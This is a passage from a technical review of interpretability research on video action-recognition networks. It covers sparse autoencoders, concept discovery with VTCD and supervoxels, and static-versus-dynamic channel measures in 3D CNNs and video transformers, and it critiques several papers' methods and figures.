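Other channels at this layer looked useful for several classes, such as yo-yo and nunchucks, or a range of ball sports. The patterns were simpler in earlier layers. One channel there responded to blobs moving upwards, and the motion kept the same direction at every $\chi$ but varied in size. The researchers concluded that such channels respond to a direction largely regardless of speed. That is plausible, but playing one pattern at several speeds and recording the response would test it directly. The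 fully connected layers after the last convolutions combined local patterns into whole scenes. One unit seemed to match a barbell above an upright body, and another a barbell above someone lying down.

The network separated "apply eye makeup" from "apply lipstick" with over 90% accuracy, even though the two actions look alike. The preferred flow for the lipstick class output contained moving eyes, a quirk of the dataset that presumably arises because people keep their eyes still while having eye makeup applied.

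The journal version, *Deep Insights into Convolutional Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues, 2019), reports the same main observations across several two-stream architectures. The evidence in both papers is mainly visual. The billiards label is based on a resemblance between generated images and real clips, which does not show whether the network needs that channel to recognise billiards.

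These networks also receive motion as precomputed optical flow. Most later models, including C3D, SlowFast and the video transformers described so far, receive only colour frames and have to derive motion from the differences between them. The two-stream pictures don't show how, or how well, these models do this. Feichtenhofer and colleagues note that their technique works on any video architecture. In a transformer with joint attention, though, even a first-layer channel's preferred input could fill the whole clip.

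### Why one channel is not one pattern

A channel's preferred input usually shows only one of the things that excite it. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation for such mixed responses, which is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so a single neuron has to represent several.

Two channels can represent three patterns, as long as all three do not occur at once. Suppose pattern A produces the values (1, 0), pattern B produces (−0.5, 0.87) and pattern C produces (−0.5, −0.87). Neither channel stands for a single pattern, but multiplying each channel's value by A's value for that channel and adding the results gives 1 when only A is present and −0.5 when only B or C is. The same method works for B and C. Setting negative results to zero leaves a positive number only for the pattern that is present. If A and B occur together, the channels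 hold (0.5, 0.87), and the calculation gives 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and zero for C. If all three occur together, the values cancel and no pattern can be recovered.

This applies to both kinds of network, though perhaps not equally. In a 3D CNN, the non-linear step acts on each channel separately, which gives some reason to expect that training will align patterns with individual channels. In a transformer, each channel of a token vector sums the outputs of all earlier attention heads and MLP blocks, so there is less reason to expect it to match a distinct pattern. This argument is based on the networks' design, and nobody seems to have measured the difference in video models.

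There is direct evidence that motion information is widely spread in transformers. In *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026) made 3,000 clips of a white ball moving on a grey background. They spread the starting positions widely enough, including off-screen, that the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in view at every moment. If a channel's value depends only on the ball's current position, its covariance with the ball's speed or acceleration within a clip averages zero, so a reliable departure from zero means that the value depends on more than current position.

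In the last layer, 707 of 768 channels differed from zero in a VideoMAE fine-tuned on SSv2 labels, as did 426 of 768 in TimeSformer and 294 of 1,024 in V-JEPA 2. None of the 768 channels did in DINOv2, an image transformer that processes each frame separately. A channel that differs from zero may still have very little motion content, since on artificial data the test detected directions with less than 0.01% of their squared length in motion signals. A channel that encodes only the frame number could also differ from zero if the ball tends to accelerate more at some frames than at others. The DINOv2 result doesn't rule this out, because DINOv2 has no frame numbers.

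### Sparse autoencoders

Grouping features from many clips into concepts, as Kowal and colleagues did, is one response to mixed channels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is another. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

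$$\text{Loss} = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each $f_i$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. With 768 channels, an SAE often has 6,144 features, eight times as many. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps most features at zero. Representing pattern B above with one feature along each channel's axis, with the correct sign, adds 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 to the second term, while a single feature along B's own direction adds only 1. If B is common enough, training should find that direction. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a two-part loss of this kind to an image transformer. The TopK variant drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest features for each vector.

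The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds do not necessarily match the patterns a network uses. Li and colleagues built artificial activations with five known motion directions and trained an SAE on them. The eight features that passed their motion test had cosine similarities of 0.57 to 0.76 with the nearest known direction, where 1 is a perfect match. This was a hard case because the five directions were nearly always active, and an SAE relies on few being active at once.

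### Sparse autoencoders on video transformers

Prisma is an open-source toolkit that loads more than 75 vision and video transformers, including V-JEPA, and can train SAEs on them. The trained SAEs Joseph and colleagues list with the 2025 release are all for the image models CLIP and DINO. These SAEs show that explained variance, a measure of reconstruction quality, means little without the number of active features. In two neighbouring layers of CLIP, one SAE explained 72% of the variance with an average of 89 active features per patch, and another explained 99% with 829.

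In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features on VideoMAE and on DINOv2 applied frame by frame. On SSv2, the standard SAE for DINOv2 explained 45% of the variance. Its features also flickered, with an average correlation of 0.28 between a feature's values in consecutive frames, compared with 0.44 for the original channels. This happens because a small change in the input can alter which 64 features are active. Adding a loss term that favoured similar features at the same place in consecutive frames reduced the flicker but worsened the reconstruction.

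The ablation used a linear probe that predicted SSv2 classes from the DINOv2 features. Setting the ten features with the largest probe weights to zero lowered accuracy from 19.1% to 18.1% with the standard SAE, and from 20.2% to 10.9% with the extra loss term. Removing ten random features did not lower accuracy. The ablation shows which features the probe depends on, but not which ones DINOv2 uses. Even the probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the features are meaningful, because an SAE whose decoder directions stayed random scored almost the same as one with learned directions (19.6% against 19.7%).

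One study scored features in VideoMAE and DINOv2 by how similar each feature's most strongly activating clips were to one another. When similarity was measured in each model's own feature space, VideoMAE scored about 0.97 and DINOv2 about 0.36. When CLIP was used to measure similarity for both, each scored about 0.68. Comparing a 3D CNN with a transformer using each network's own feature space could produce a similar false gap.

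Li and colleagues also altered the activations that the models' own classifiers receive. They trained SAEs with the loss above on 4,000 SSv2 clips per model, used the ball clips to test which features were linked to motion, and removed those features' directions from every token. For comparison, they removed the same number of features with no clear link to the ball's motion, and the same number drawn at random from all features that had not passed the test. They measured accuracy on 1,740 SSv2 clips.

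| | VideoMAE, fine-tuned | V-JEPA 2 | TimeSformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | last | last | second to last |
| Variance explained by the SAE | 59% | 67% | 94% |
| Active features per token | 40.5 | 57.5 | 3.4 |
| Features removed | 109 | 62 | 16 |
| Accuracy, nothing removed | 62.9% | 68.1% | 49.5% |
| Accuracy without motion features | 57.2% | 57.8% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy without features unrelated to the ball's motion | 60.2% | 54.0% | 45.5% |
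| Accuracy without random features | 60.2% | 56.2% | 49.0% |

VideoMAE was the only model in which removing the motion features did more damage than removing any other type. In V-JEPA 2, it did the least damage. On 35 pairs of classes that differ in a single aspect of motion, such as pushing something left or right, removing the motion features lowered each model's accuracy by about two percentage points or less. Li and colleagues suggest that the classifier may infer motion by combining features for an object's position at successive moments. The ball clips may also have lacked the kinds of motion that matter in SSv2. In VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2, the features were removed after the last layer, so the experiment tested what the classifier uses, not how earlier layers compute it.

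Forcing single features to extreme values had clearer effects. Setting one VideoMAE feature linked to horizontal speed to a large constant switched the prediction between "turning the camera left" and "turning the camera right" in 62% of the clips tested. Six such tests on VideoMAE's motion features switched the prediction in at least half the clips, while none did on an equal number of features unrelated to the ball's motion. In V-JEPA 2, five tests on motion features and four on unrelated features reached that level, and in TimeSformer, three and four did. The constant was far above the features' usual values, so these results show that a feature can change the prediction, but not that it normally does.

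### The missing 3D CNNs

There appears to be no published SAE for a 3D CNN, though nothing in the math prevents training one. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on a convolutional image network by treating the channel values at each position as one vector. A 3D CNN has such a vector at every position in space and time, and even in C3D's late layers this vector has fewer dimensions than a ViT-Base token.

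The evidence on individual units so far comes from different methods for the two kinds of network. For convolutional networks, it is mostly pictures from two-stream networks that receive optical flow, and for transformers, it is increasingly SAE features and interventions. The pictures suggest recognisable objects and movements, while the SAE studies find features whose role in the decision is often unclear. The methods alone could explain this contrast, since interventions can expose a weak interpretation that a picture would not test.

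## Finding concepts shared across videos

Concept discovery collects regions with similar features from many videos, rather than interpreting channels one at a time. A person can then look at a whole collection and recognise what its regions share, such as hands or containers. The published methods all divide each video into space-time regions, group the regions by their features, and score each group by how much the network's output depends on it. The methods for 3D CNNs and for transformers carry out these steps differently, which affects the concepts they can find.

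### Concepts in 3D CNNs

In *Spatial-temporal Concept based Explanation of 3D ConvNets*, Ji, Wang and Kato (2023) adapted a method designed for images to C3D, R3D and I3D. They trained each network from scratch on 16-frame clips from ten randomly chosen classes of Kinetics-700, a larger version of Kinetics-400.

Their method first divides a video into supervoxels, which are blocks of similarly coloured pixels that extend over time, such as a swinging arm. The clustering algorithm SLIC does this at three levels of detail, with 15, 50 and 80 supervoxels per video. The method then resizes each supervoxel to the network's normal input size, fills the empty areas with grey, and runs it through the network by itself. It takes the supervoxel's features from the last layer before the classifier. For each class, the method sorts the supervoxels from 200 videos into 25 clusters, which are the concepts,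 and keeps the 40 supervoxels nearest to each cluster's centre. The clusters group regions that produce similar features in isolation, but a hand might produce different features in a real clip, where it appears next to the object it is holding.

To score a concept, a linear classifier learns to separate its supervoxels' features from those of random videos. The vector $v_c$ at right angles to the classifier's boundary then points towards the concept. With $f(x_n)$ for the features of video $n$, $F$ for the class score and $N$ for the number of videos in the class,

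$$I_c(x_n) = \nabla F(f(x_n))\cdot v_c, \qquad S_c = \frac{\text{number of videos with } I_c(x_n) > 0}{N}$$

$I_c$ is the rate at which the class score rises as the features move towards the concept, and $S_c$ is the share of videos in which $I_c$ is positive. Kowal (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Concepts Across Space and Time*, points out that a score like $S_c$ depends only on the sign of $I_c$. For example, across 100 videos, a concept with $I_c = 0.001$ in every video has $S_c = 1$, while one with $I_c = 5$ in 60 videos and slightly below zero in the rest has $S_c = 0.6$.

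Using the last layer adds another problem. In the standard versions of R3D and I3D, a single linear layer turns these features into class scores. The gradient is then that layer's weights, which are the same for every video, so $I_c$ has the same sign for all of them and $S_c$ can only be 0 or 1. Averaging over the 50 groups of random videos that Ji and colleagues prepared would give values in between, but those values would measure how stable the direction of $v_c$ is, not how many videos the concept influences.

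They tested the ranking on 480 other videos. In one test they added the regions belonging to five concepts to a blank clip, and in the other they removed five concepts from the full clip. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | C3D | R3D | I3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full clip | 79.6 | 75.6 | 85.6 |
| Five highest-ranked concepts added | 58.5 | 46.7 | 61.9 |
| Five random concepts added | 55.8 | 41.3 | 56.7 |
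| Five lowest-ranked concepts added | 52.3 | 41.5 | 55.8 |
| Five highest-ranked concepts removed | 43.5 | 24.4 | 41.9 |
| Five random concepts removed | 45.0 | 28.1 | 44.0 |
| Five lowest-ranked concepts removed | 47.7 | 28.1 | 46.3 |

The highest-ranked concepts matter most here, but not by much. For C3D, removing them lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points more than removing random ones, a difference of seven of the 480 videos. When only one concept was added, the ranking failed for I3D, with the top concept giving 23.3% accuracy, compared with 25.8% for a random one and 25.4% for the lowest-ranked one. R3D lost more than 60% of its accuracy even when the five concepts removed were random, so most of the damage seems to come from cutting large grey holes in the clip. The test also doesn't match concepts by size, and removing a larger one tends to do more damage whatever it contains.

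The ranking worked better on the KTH dataset. Adding C3D's five highest-ranked concepts gave 46.2% accuracy, while adding five random ones gave 32.9%. The full clip gave 91.3%. When Ji and colleagues used 15 coarser concepts instead of 25, accuracy with the top five rose to 73.8%, and they concluded that larger concepts are more informative in low-resolution video. But accuracy with five random concepts also rose, to 71.8%. Both increases probably occurred just because five concepts out of 15 restore more of the clip than five out of 25.

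Their pictures are more convincing than these margins. For the class "bending back", C3D's two top concepts (scores 0.94 and 0.89) show body parts and the bending action, while the two lowest (0.26 and 0.25) show mostly background. However, a single frame of a bent back might be enough to produce the same top concepts, so the pictures don't establish that C3D responds to the movement.

### Tubelets instead of supervoxels

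Kowal and colleagues call their 2024 method Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD). They describe earlier concept discovery as limited to still images, which overlooks the work on 3D CNNs. They applied VTCD to four transformers:

- TCOW, which learned from synthetic videos to follow an object even while something else hides it. It receives the object's outline in the first frame.
- VideoMAE with self-supervised training on SSv2.
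- VideoMAE with training on SSv2 labels.
- InternVideo, which learned to match videos and images with text, using 12 million clips and 100 million captioned images.

VTCD finds its regions in the network's features, not in the pixels. It runs the whole clip through the network and clusters the key vectors of each attention head separately, in every layer. SLIC does the clustering here too. In its usual form, it starts with centres spaced evenly over the clip and assigns each token $i$ to the centre $k$ with the smallest

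$$D_{ik}^2 = \lVert z_i - \mu_k\rVert^2 + \frac{m^2}{g^2}\,\lVert p_i - p_k\rVert^2$$

where $z_i$ is the token's key vector, $\mu_k$ the average key vector of the cluster, $p_i$ and $p_k$ their positions, $g$ the initial spacing of the centres and $m$ a setting called compactness. It then moves the centres to the middle of their clusters and repeats. With $m = 0.1$ and $g = 5$, a distance of ten positions adds 0.04 to $D^2$. SLIC also requires each region to be connected. The resulting regions are the tubelets, up to 12 per video, and VTCD represents each by the average of its key vectors.

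Supervoxels depend only on the pixels, so they are the same for every layer and every network, whereas tubelets can differ from one head to the next. For example, in layer 5 of TCOW, one head's tubelets follow falling objects and another's mark fixed positions in the frame. This makes tubelets more informative about the network, but it also allows a poor choice of $m$ to distort them. Kowal and colleagues had to tune $m$ separately for each model, from 0.01 for TCOW to 0.15 for InternVideo.

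### Grouping features that can be negative

With 30 videos per run, each head yields up to 360 tubelet vectors. Image methods for CNNs often group such vectors by non-negative matrix factorisation. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix $T$, it finds

$$T \approx HC, \qquad H \ge 0,\ C \ge 0$$

Each row of $C$ is a concept, and each row of $H$ gives the amounts of the concepts in one tubelet. Neither matrix has negative entries, so their product can't have any either. The closest this method can get to the vector (2, −2) is therefore (2, 0), which loses half of the vector's squared length.

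Most CNN features come after a ReLU, so they are never negative. Kowal and colleagues attribute the negative values in transformers to GELU, a smoother function that transformers often use instead of ReLU. But keys come straight from a matrix multiplication, so they would be negative about as often with any non-linearity.

VTCD uses a variant called convex non-negative matrix factorisation:

$$T \approx H\,(GT), \qquad H \ge 0,\ G \ge 0,\ \text{each row of } G \text{ adds up to } 1$$

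Now each concept is a row of $GT$, a weighted average of real tubelets, so its entries can be negative where the tubelets' entries are. If two concepts are the tubelets (3, −1) and (1, −3), then (2, −2) is half of the first plus half of the second. (The published formula averages over channels instead of tubelets, probably because a matrix was transposed. The version here is the standard one.) VTCD chooses the number of concepts for each head using a measure of how well the clusters separate.

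### Scoring concepts when heads are redundant

Masking one concept at a time can miss important concepts in a transformer if several heads carry the same information. Suppose heads A and B are interchangeable and head C is useless. Accuracy is 80% if either A or B is on and 20% if both are off. Switching off any one head leaves accuracy at 80%, so A and B look as useless as C.

Now suppose that a researcher switches off each head with a probability of one half, many times over. In the trials with A off, B is also off half the time, and the average loss is 30 points. In the trials with C off, both A and B are off only a quarter of the time, and the average loss is 15 points. A and B now rank above C. VTCD's score applies this idea to concepts in all layers at once:

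$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (P - P_k)\,\mathbb{1}[\,c_i \in C_k\,]$$

$P$ is the performance of the intact model, $P_k$ is its performance with the random set of concepts $C_k$ masked, and the last factor is 1 if the set contains concept $i$ and 0 if not. Because the formula divides by all $K$ trials, A and C would score 15 and 7.5 points. C scores well above zero even though it does nothing, so these scores are useful for ranking concepts but don't measure how much each contributes.

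According to Kowal, each random set contains about half of all concepts. VTCD draws 4,000 sets per model, or 8,000 for TCOW, whose scores took longer to settle. Even 4,000 sets are too few to rank every concept reliably. If performance varies between trials with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference in average performance between the roughly 2,000 trials that mask a concept and those that don't has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Concepts whose effects differ by less than that could be ranked in any order.

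The effect of a mask depends on which vectors it sets to zero. A token whose key is zero has a match of 0 with every query. Because $\exp(0)$ is 1, the token still receives attention and its value still reaches other tokens. Masking only the keys would therefore change the attention pattern without removing the region.

Redundancy may not be unique to transformers. R3D also has residual connections, which let information bypass a masked layer. Nobody appears to have tested joint masking on a 3D CNN, so the claim that masking one concept at a time is good enough for convolutional networks is based on work with images.

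### How well VTCD's ranking holds up

Kowal and colleagues ran deletion tests on the concepts, removing either the most or the least important first. The curves plot overlap with the correct outline for TCOW and accuracy on a target class for VideoMAE, averaged over ten random SSv2 classes. For comparison, the researchers replaced the tubelets with random crops. Each cell gives the area under the curve with the most important concepts removed first (lower is better), then with the least important removed first (higher is better).

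| Regions and scoring | TCOW | VideoMAE, label-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops, masking one concept at a time | 0.174 / 0.274 | 0.240 / 0.300 |
| Random crops, joint masking | 0.166 / 0.284 | 0.157 / 0.607 |
| Tubelets, joint masking (VTCD) | 0.102 / 0.288 | 0.094 / 0.625 |

Joint masking made more difference than tubelets for VideoMAE, but less for TCOW. A gradient-based score did about as well as joint masking on TCOW but much worse on VideoMAE, so redundancy among heads may be more of a problem in some transformers than in others.

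VideoMAE's accuracy rose as the researchers removed up to 70% of its least important concepts. They attribute this to the loss of irrelevant information. However, each accuracy curve is measured on videos from a single class, so a model that always predicted that class would score 100%. Removing evidence for other classes could therefore raise accuracy without making the model better at recognising actions.

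The pruning experiment has a similar weakness. Kowal and colleagues ranked VideoMAE's heads using training videos from six SSv2 classes that involve spills, removed the least important heads, and then measured accuracy on validation videos from the same classes.

| Heads removed | Accuracy on six spill classes | Reported computation (GFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 180.5 |
| 33% | 41.4% | 121.5 |
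| 50% | 37.8% | 91.1 |

Removing a third of the heads raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and removing half didn't lower it. With six classes, a model couldn't score well by always giving the same answer, so the heads kept by the ranking must preserve most of what distinguishes one spill from another. The experiment doesn't show how removing heads affected accuracy on the other 168 classes, and heads that are unimportant for spills may be essential for some of them.

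The reported reduction in computation also looks too large for removing heads alone. In a ViT-Base with 1,568 tokens, the MLP blocks account for about 89 of the 180.5 GFLOPs, and removing heads doesn't change that amount. Removing a third of the heads should leave about 151 GFLOPs, and removing half should leave about 136. The published figures match a 33% or 50% reduction in every part of each layer, including the MLP block.

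TCOW allows a more direct check because the correct outlines of the objects in its synthetic videos are known. The best-matching VTCD concepts overlapped with containers by 73.8%, with objects that hide the target by 69.7%, and with the target itself by only 19.2%. TCOW's own output reached 78.2%, 76.8% and 36.8%, while random crops reached 43.3%, 31.5% and 3.0%. TCOW therefore has features that outline containers well. But these concepts were the best matches among all those found, and a researcher without the correct outlines might not have picked the same ones.

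### Concepts that four transformers share

To look for shared concepts, Kowal and colleagues ran VTCD on all four models with videos from two SSv2 classes, "rolling something across a flat surface" and "dropping something behind something". They kept the most important 15% of each model's concepts, took one concept from each model and compared the regions these covered. If $B_1$ to $B_4$ are the regions, the overlap score is

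$$R = \frac{|B_1 \cap B_2 \cap B_3 \cap B_4|}{|B_1 \cup B_2 \cup B_3 \cup B_4|}$$

Suppose each region contains 10 tokens. If all four regions share 5 tokens and have no other overlap, the intersection is 5, the union is 5 + 4 × 5 = 25, and $R$ is 20%. With 4 shared tokens, $R$ is 4/28, or 14%. Two models that share 5 of 10 tokens would score 5/15, or 33%, so a score for four models will usually look low compared with the overlaps researchers report for pairs.

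Forty sets of four concepts passed the threshold, with a mean $R$ of 17.1%, compared with 0.6% over all possible sets. This comparison exaggerates the result, because only sets with an $R$ above 15% qualified, so their mean had to be above 15%. Also, if each model contributed 100 concepts, there would be 100 million possible sets, and some would overlap by chance. A fairer baseline would compare each model's regions with the other models' regions from different videos and count how many sets still pass. This should remove most matches based on objects but keep those based on fixed positions.

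A high overlap also shows only that the models mark the same place, since one model may mark a ball because it is round and another because it is moving.

### Positions, objects and events

Kowal and colleagues found that the shared concepts change with depth. In the early layers, concepts correspond to positions and divide the clip into connected blocks. Concepts in the middle layers follow individual objects and, in every model except TCOW, hands. The deeper layers have concepts for events. In three models, a concept marks the container before an object drops into it, and in two, a concept follows an object in someone's hand until it falls.

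InternVideo is the exception at this last stage. Kowal and colleagues attribute this to its training, which was mostly on still images, and to its limited modelling of time. That is plausible, but InternVideo also differs from the other models in its training task and dataset size, and they did not test these factors separately. VideoMAE, which is self-supervised, did have event concepts, even though it was trained without labels for containers or dropping.

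For label-trained VideoMAE on "dropping something into something", the most important concept, in layer 11, covers the object until it drops and then both the object and the container. The second, in layer 8, covers the container but not the object, leaving a ring shape. The third is a position concept in layer 4. In TCOW, the top concept, in layer 5, follows the target and similar-looking objects nearby. A concept in layer 9 also follows the target through the whole video. Kowal and colleagues suggest that TCOW first identifies possible distractors and then uses this information to track the right object. They did not test this by removing the layer 5 concept and checking whether tracking in layer 9 got worse.

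Layers 6 and 12 matter most in VideoMAE, while in TCOW layer 3 matters most and the final layer least. This may be because a classifier needs event concepts at the end, while a tracker already has most of what it needs early on.

Evidence for the three stages is uneven. Kowal and colleagues tested the object stage numerically by using VTCD concepts to outline moving objects in DAVIS'16, a video segmentation benchmark. The overlap with the correct outlines was 45.0% for self-supervised VideoMAE, 43.1% for label-trained VideoMAE and 45.8% for InternVideo. Refining the outlines with SAM, a separate segmentation model, raised the overlap to between 66.6% and 68.1%. The team used correct outlines to choose the heads, and the outline in the first frame to choose the concept, but the concept then had to follow the object without further help. All three models therefore appear to have features that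 stay with an object as it moves.

The position stage has two possible explanations. Tokens carry their position from the start, so early layers could well group them by it. But SLIC also starts from an even grid and will return something close to that grid where a layer's features vary little across the clip. It would do this for all four models, producing blocks that overlap across models. Running VTCD on a network with random weights could show how many position concepts come from the clustering itself.

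Event concepts rest on people's interpretation of the videos, and they are the easiest to get wrong. Li and colleagues describe a "coupling problem" in which anything that moves also changes how individual frames look, so a set of static features can produce the same activations as a feature for motion. A concept that covers an object in a hand until it drops might just respond to the sight of a hand touching something. A sparse autoencoder that Dokme and Vishwanath trained on DINOv2 has a feature that responds to clips of "pushing something off the table", mostly at the pushing hand. DINOv2 has no access to motion, but someone browsing the clips could easily call this feature an event concept. The order of the stages does fit a probing study that Li and colleagues cite, in which the direction of motion becomes decodable at particular depths.

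### What "universal" covers

Kowal and colleagues call a mechanism universal if it appears in video transformers trained on different tasks. Their evidence comes from four models, two of which are VideoMAEs trained on the same dataset, one with labels and one by self-supervision. VideoMAEs trained with labels normally start from self-supervised weights, so the first may have inherited the concepts it shares with the second. The match between TCOW and the other models is stronger evidence, since TCOW was trained on a different task using synthetic videos.

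None of the four is a 3D CNN, so the results can't show whether the progression from positions to objects to events comes from self-attention. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because image CNNs also move from simple patterns to recognisable objects as depth increases, as Kowal and colleagues mention. A 3D CNN might show all three stages, or it might lack the position concepts because it applies the same filters everywhere in the clip.

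The method itself also favours objects. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that SLIC's preference for compact regions makes it hard to find concepts that are not confined to one place. When a camera pans, the whole frame moves, but SLIC still divides it into about 12 pieces. Two hands pulling apart end up in separate tubelets, and neither tubelet's averaged key vector necessarily records that the hands are moving in opposite directions. Some SSv2 classes depend on such motion, including turning the camera left or right. For such a class, VTCD might report only hands and objects even if the model relies on the movement of the entire scene.

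Sparse autoencoders avoid this restriction because they treat each token separately, so a feature can be active anywhere. One of Dokme and Vishwanath's DINOv2 features responds to flat surfaces in videos of holding, pushing, pouring and dropping. But such features can flicker from frame to frame. Tubelets are easier to follow because SLIC forces them to be continuous, even if the network's own features are not.

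### Later methods and the missing comparison

Some newer work builds concepts into the model instead of looking for them afterwards. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) uses a concept bottleneck, a layer before the classifier that forces every prediction to go through recognisable concepts. It proposes a new approach partly because some existing methods need extra computation to run an optimisation for every explanation. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (2026) scores each segment of a video on a list of concepts and trains a transformer on the sequence of scores. On videos of multi-step procedures, detailed text descriptions and simple object and action names gave similar accuracy. This pilot study describes concept-based video recognition as still at an early stage. Both approaches give a new model concepts that people can read, but they don't show what an existing 3D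 CNN or transformer has learned.

Kowal's dissertation does compare concepts in a CNN and a transformer, but for still images. No study that runs one concept-discovery method on both a 3D CNN and a video transformer has come to light, though one may exist. The two main studies are too different to stand in for it:

| | Ji and colleagues | Kowal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | C3D, R3D, I3D | TCOW, two VideoMAEs, InternVideo |
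| Regions come from | pixels | keys of each attention head |
| Layers | last one before the classifier | all |
| Videos | 200 per class | 30 per run |
| Importance | sign of a gradient | loss under random joint masking |
| Test removes | parts of the clip | parts of the features |

VTCD could run on a 3D CNN with a few changes. Convex factorisation accepts features without negative values, and joint masking works on any component. A 3D CNN has no attention heads, so a researcher would have to cluster all of a layer's channels together or divide them into groups. Temporal resolution is a harder problem, because for a 16-frame clip of 224 by 224 pixels, C3D's last convolution layers have 2 × 14 × 14 positions and VideoMAE has 8 × 14 × 14 tokens. A C3D tubelet could follow an object over two time steps at most, and this alone could make its overlap with a VideoMAE tubelet low. Averaging VideoMAE's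 tokens down to two time steps before clustering would make the comparison fairer but discard some of the movement detail that the comparison is meant to examine.

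## Measuring static and dynamic information

Overlapping concepts don't show whether models respond to appearance or to movement. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) defines static bias as a tendency to predict actions from static cues, such as objects or the background, instead of human movement. When the background strongly influences the prediction, the problem is called background bias.

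Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, measured static and dynamic information channel by channel in both 3D CNNs and video transformers. They extended the work in *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022), which they revised in 2024. (Kowal also led the work on VTCD, but these are separate papers.)

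### Restyled videos and shuffled frames

The method uses pairs of clips that share one kind of information and differ in the other. For a dynamic pair, Kowal and colleagues rendered one video in two painted styles. Restyling changes colour, brightness and texture, but not how the objects move. For a static pair, they took two copies of a video in one style and shuffled the frames of each into a different random order. Both copies contain the same frames, but their movements differ.

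The network processes both clips, and the method averages each channel of a chosen layer over all places and times, which leaves one number per channel for each clip. Repeating this for many videos produces two lists of numbers for each channel. The channel's score is the correlation between them:

$$r_F^i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(z_1^F(i),\, z_2^F(i)\right)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}\left(z_1^F(i)\right)\operatorname{Var}\left(z_2^F(i)\right)}}$$

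Here $F$ is the shared information, static or dynamic, and $z_1^F(i)$ and $z_2^F(i)$ are the averages of channel $i$ for the first and second clips.

Suppose a channel gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four videos in one style, and 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the same videos in another. The dynamic correlation is 1, because the values rise and fall together. If the channel gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the videos in one frame order, and 3, 1, 4 and 2 in another, the static correlation is 0. The channel is therefore sensitive to frame order but not to style. In general, a high static correlation means that frame order makes little difference to a channel's average, and a high dynamic correlation means that colour and texture make little difference.

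### From correlations to layer scores

To score a whole layer, Kowal and colleagues combine the correlations of its $N$ channels and apply a softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to one. Their published formula is

$$S_F = \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_F^i, \qquad N_F = \frac{e^{S_F}}{e^{S_{\text{static}}}+e^{S_{\text{dynamic}}}+e^{S_{\text{identical}}}}\; N$$

The third term comes from pairing each clip with itself, so every correlation in it is 1. They state that $S_{\text{identical}}$ is 1 for all layers, but a sum over $N$ channels would give $N$. With 2,048 channels and a static correlation of 0.9 in each, the static sum would be 1,843 and the identical sum would be 2,048. The softmax would give almost everything to the identical pairs. The stated value of 1 requires an average, so $S_F$ should be the sum divided by $N$.

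If the average correlations are 0.9 for static pairs, 0.4 for dynamic pairs and 1 for identical pairs, their exponentials are 2.46, 1.49 and 2.72. Dividing each by their total of 6.67 gives 36.9% static, 22.4% dynamic and 40.8% identical. Kowal and colleagues describe such percentages as the share of channels that encode each factor, but the calculation doesn't count channels. In this example, every channel could have a static correlation of 0.9 and a dynamic correlation of 0.4.

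The softmax also keeps both shares within a narrow range, from 15.5% to 42.2% if both correlations lie between 0 and 1. Raising the dynamic correlation in the example from 0.4 to 0.8 increases its share by less than eight percentage points, to 30.1%, and lowers the static share to 33.2%, although the static correlation hasn't changed.

A reader can undo the squeeze. If $p_F$ is a factor's share and $p_{\text{identical}}$ is what remains after subtracting the static and dynamic shares from 100%, then

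$$S_F = 1 + \ln\frac{p_F}{p_{\text{identical}}}$$

This assumes that the published percentages follow the averaged formula, but at least one doesn't quite fit. For a segmentation transformer, a static share of 39.6% leaves only 38.5% for identical pairs, so the static correlation would have to be above 1. The recovered values below are therefore estimates.

### Sorting individual channels

The second score classifies each channel separately, using a threshold of 0.5 for both correlations:

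| | Static correlation | Dynamic correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Static channel | above 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| Dynamic channel | below 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Joint channel | above 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Residual channel | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |

A channel with correlations of 0.9 and 0.3 counts as static, and so does one with 0.51 and 0.49, even though its correlations for the two kinds of pair are almost equal. Kowal and colleagues chose 0.5 because it is halfway between no correlation and perfect positive correlation. They also tried thresholds up to 0.8, which produced more residual channels but the same contrast between networks.

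### 3D CNNs and transformers under one test

The main comparison uses networks trained on Kinetics-400 labels. The convolutional networks are C2D, I3D, X3D, SlowFast, and SlowFast's two pathways trained alone, called SlowOnly and FastOnly. The transformers are TimeSformer and MViT, which reduces its resolution in stages. Kowal and colleagues ran all of them on restyled validation videos from ActivityNet, whose actions are similar to those in Kinetics. They used existing weights for every network except FastOnly, which they trained themselves.

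The last layer of every single-stream network had a larger static share than dynamic share, though the difference was much smaller in FastOnly. I3D and SlowOnly had about the same dynamic share as C2D, whose filters each cover a single frame. This suggests that the time filters in these 3D CNNs added little dynamic information.

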